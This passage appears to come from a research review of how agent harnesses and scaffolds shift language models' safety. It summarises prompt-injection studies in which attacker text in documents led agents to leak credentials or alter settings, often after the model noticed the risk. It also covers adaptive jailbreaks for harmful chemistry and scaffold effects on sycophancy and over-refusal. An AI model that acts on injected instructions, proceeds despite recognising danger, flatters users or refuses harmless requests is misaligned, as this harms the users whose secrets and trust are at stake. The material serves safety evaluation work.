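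A harness can also change which of two models is safer. For *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 cases in which a user asks for ordinary work, such as setting up a connection or making a payment, and one of the documents involved contains an attacker's instruction. They tested 14 pairings of model and harness, running each case three times. GPT-5.4 judged whether each attack succeeded, and its verdicts matched programmed checks on 89.7% of a sample of 360 runs.

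Four of the models ran in all three harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Nanobot, another open-source agent. None of these harnesses is native to any of the models. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

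In OpenClaw, MiniMax M3's ASR is 23.5 points lower than GLM-5.2's. A developer who chose MiniMax for that reason but ran it in Nanobot would get an ASR of 26.8%, more than double GLM's 12.6%. Most of the reversal comes from GLM, whose ASR was 42.1 points lower in Nanobot than in OpenClaw, while MiniMax's was only 4.4 points lower. GLM still completed 92.9% of users' tasks in Nanobot, so its lower ASR didn't come from failing at the tasks. In Hermes Agent, MiniMax again had the lower ASR.

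The reversal is too large to be variation between runs, since the standard deviations for these four results are between 1.6 and 4.2 points. However, Bai and colleagues ran OpenClaw at its lowest thinking setting and otherwise kept the providers' defaults. If GLM needs to think to resist an attack and MiniMax doesn't, that setting alone could have reversed their order. It can't explain all the differences between harnesses, though, because DeepSeek's model did worse in Hermes Agent than in OpenClaw.

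Bai and colleagues suspect that the harnesses differ in how they show the model where text came from and what the user has authorised. In one case, GLM released newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but refused the same request in Nanobot. A harness that clearly labels a document as outside material makes it easier for the model to treat the document's instructions cautiously. The researchers acknowledge, though, that reading individual runs can't establish the cause of the difference.

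GLM explicitly identified a risk in 92.2% of its runs in OpenClaw and only 61.9% in Hermes Agent, yet attacks succeeded more than twice as often in OpenClaw. The two detection rates aren't fully comparable, because some harnesses reveal more of a model's reasoning than others. Still, GLM must often have recognised a problem in OpenClaw and gone ahead anyway, much as Kimi K3 did in Codex.

In all three harnesses, attacks succeeded most often when the agent was setting up the harness itself, for example by editing its connections, passwords or policies. The user had asked for these edits, and the attacker's text typically changed only one sensitive value in them. An approval prompt might not help much, because the user expects the edit and could easily approve it without reading every line.

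### Adding a harness to a bare model

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, measured how adding a harness affects a model's safety. They put four GPT models into five harnesses built for chemistry and biomedical research, none made by OpenAI, and sent them 50 requests for help in making substances more harmful. In the direct test, they sent each request three times without changing the wording. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker reworded the request based on the model's earlier answers.

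The table gives the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful answer. For the harnesses, it shows the lowest and highest of the five results.

| Model | Direct: model alone | Direct: in a harness | Adaptive: model alone | Adaptive: in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 2–72 | 56 | 36–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4–50 | 2 | 38–60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 8–28 | 10 | 28–66 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 2–4 | 2 | 8–30 |

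GPT-5.5 changed the most in the adaptive test. On its own, it gave harmful answers to 1 of 50 requests. In the five harnesses, it gave harmful answers to 19 to 30 of the 50. Its explicit refusal rate fell from 80% to between 6% and 20%.

But the 2% baseline looks suspiciously low. An adaptive attacker should do at least as well as a simple, fixed rewording, which got GPT-5.5 on its own to give harmful answers to 26% of the requests. The researchers also ran the adaptive test only once per model and harness. With the fixed rewording, the harnesses changed GPT-5.5's rate by between −10 and +24 points, still a large range, but much smaller changes than the jump from 2% to 60%.

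The direct test is easier to interpret because the requests were identical. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 2% to 20% in the ChemToolAgent harness and to 72% in DrugAgent, but stayed at 2% in STELLA. GPT-6 Luna's rate barely changed in any of them. A harness can also make a model safer. In the adaptive test, GPT-5.2's rate was 56% when the model ran on its own and 36% in CACTUS.

Greater scientific ability doesn't explain the increases in harmful answers. Harmful answers became more common in both ChemToolAgent and DrugAgent, but ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's score on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 68%, while DrugAgent lowered it to 28%. The judges were language models, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers would work.

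Lee and colleagues turned off parts of two harnesses, STELLA and Biomni, to find the cause. In the adaptive test with GPT-5.5, STELLA's rate was 54% with everything on, 52% without its external tools and 56% without its memory. Biomni's rate was 56% with tools and 60% without. So tools and memory don't seem to cause most of the increase with GPT-5.5. The remaining possible causes are the harnesses' instructions and the way they split a request into several model calls. The researchers consider these tests exploratory, because removing one part of a harness can disrupt the others.

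### How far question format explains the shifts

A harness can also change a safety score by changing the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses. They only had to answer questions, and had no files to damage or secrets to leak. Each score is the share of answers that were safe.

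In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model could reason and use simple tools before answering. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer. The third, map-reduce, split the question into parts, gave each part to a separate "worker" call, and combined the results. The overall score was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

Much of the drop with map-reduce seems to come from a change in question format. The questions on bias, truthfulness and sycophancy were multiple choice, but the model usually left out the answer options when it split a question up. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of which began with visible options. In those 75 runs, the worker in any given position received the options at most five times. The final step received the whole question, but also the workers' answers, which most workers had written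 without seeing the options.

Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and tested five models on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness:

| Model | Safe answers: direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
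| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus lost 32 safe answers under map-reduce, and a new prompt that gave the workers the options recovered 29 of them (91%). The same change recovered 40% of GPT-5.2's loss and none of Llama 4's. Lost options therefore account for a large part of the drop in most of these models, though the new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may have helped in other ways.

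Question format affected scores even without map-reduce. In a separate experiment, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were higher by 4.8 points on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy. Some of these gaps may come from the marking, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones.

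Individual models changed much more than the averages did. Map-reduce raised the overall sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. When Opus split up a question, it repeated the user's opinions or political leanings about half the time, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Answers tended to be more sycophantic when this happened, but that is only a correlation.

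Scores can also improve overall while a model gets worse on part of the test. With map-reduce, scores on the over-refusal test rose by 8.4 points, and GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But the test also includes requests that a model should refuse, and Llama 4 refused 83.2% of those, down from 94.4%.

Lost answer options can't explain the results from V³AST-Bench or HarnessRisk, because their tasks have no answer options. Both count actions the agent took, such as sending out a secret or changing a setting.

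### Permissions, presentation and distance from training

Permissions don't explain the safety differences in V³AST-Bench, because Feng and colleagues turned off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and sandbox. The default settings would probably have prevented some of the harm, so the results may make the native harnesses look less safe than they are in normal use. Bai and colleagues compared harnesses with different tools and permissions, which could account for part of the variation they found.

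There is more evidence that the harness's instructions and its presentation of untrusted text matter. In V³AST-Bench, ten of the eleven models had a higher ASR when the danger came from material the agent read than when it came from the user, though the two groups had different tasks. How a harness labels such material could therefore make a difference. Kimi's reasoning in Codex suggests that instructions matter too, but it comes from a single run.

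Gringras provides the best controlled evidence on instructions. In one experiment, three versions of a scaffold made the same number of calls and differed only in how strictly they told the model to check its answer for bias. With the strictest version, all six models did worse on the bias questions than when they answered directly. The drop ranged from 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models often answered that the passage didn't contain the answer, even when it did. The mildest version changed no model's score by more than 4 points. Evidently, wording alone can change a safety score, and an instruction meant to make a model more careful can lower it. The experiment used quiz questions, and no one in these studies ran the equivalent test on a coding agent.

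The remaining explanation is that a model may learn safe habits that depend on its training harness, such as asking for permission through a particular argument of the shell tool, and lose them in a harness that works differently. Opus 4.8's low ASR in Claude Code fits this explanation, if Anthropic did train Claude there, but the GPT models' high ASR in Codex doesn't, unless the instruction to keep going raised ASR more than familiarity with the harness lowered it.

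None of these studies isolates how much a model's safety changes because a harness differs from the one it was trained in. Each compares finished models in harnesses that differ in many ways at once, and none tests a model before and after training in a particular harness. Researchers could do this with an open model and the tasks that Feng and colleagues have published. They would train one copy in Claude Code, leave another as it was, and test both in Claude Code and Pi. If the untrained copy had an ASR of 60% in both harnesses, and the trained copy had 40% in Claude Code but 55% in Pi, training would have lowered the ASR by 20 points in Claude Code but only 5 in Pi. The other 15 points of improvement would not have carried over to Pi.
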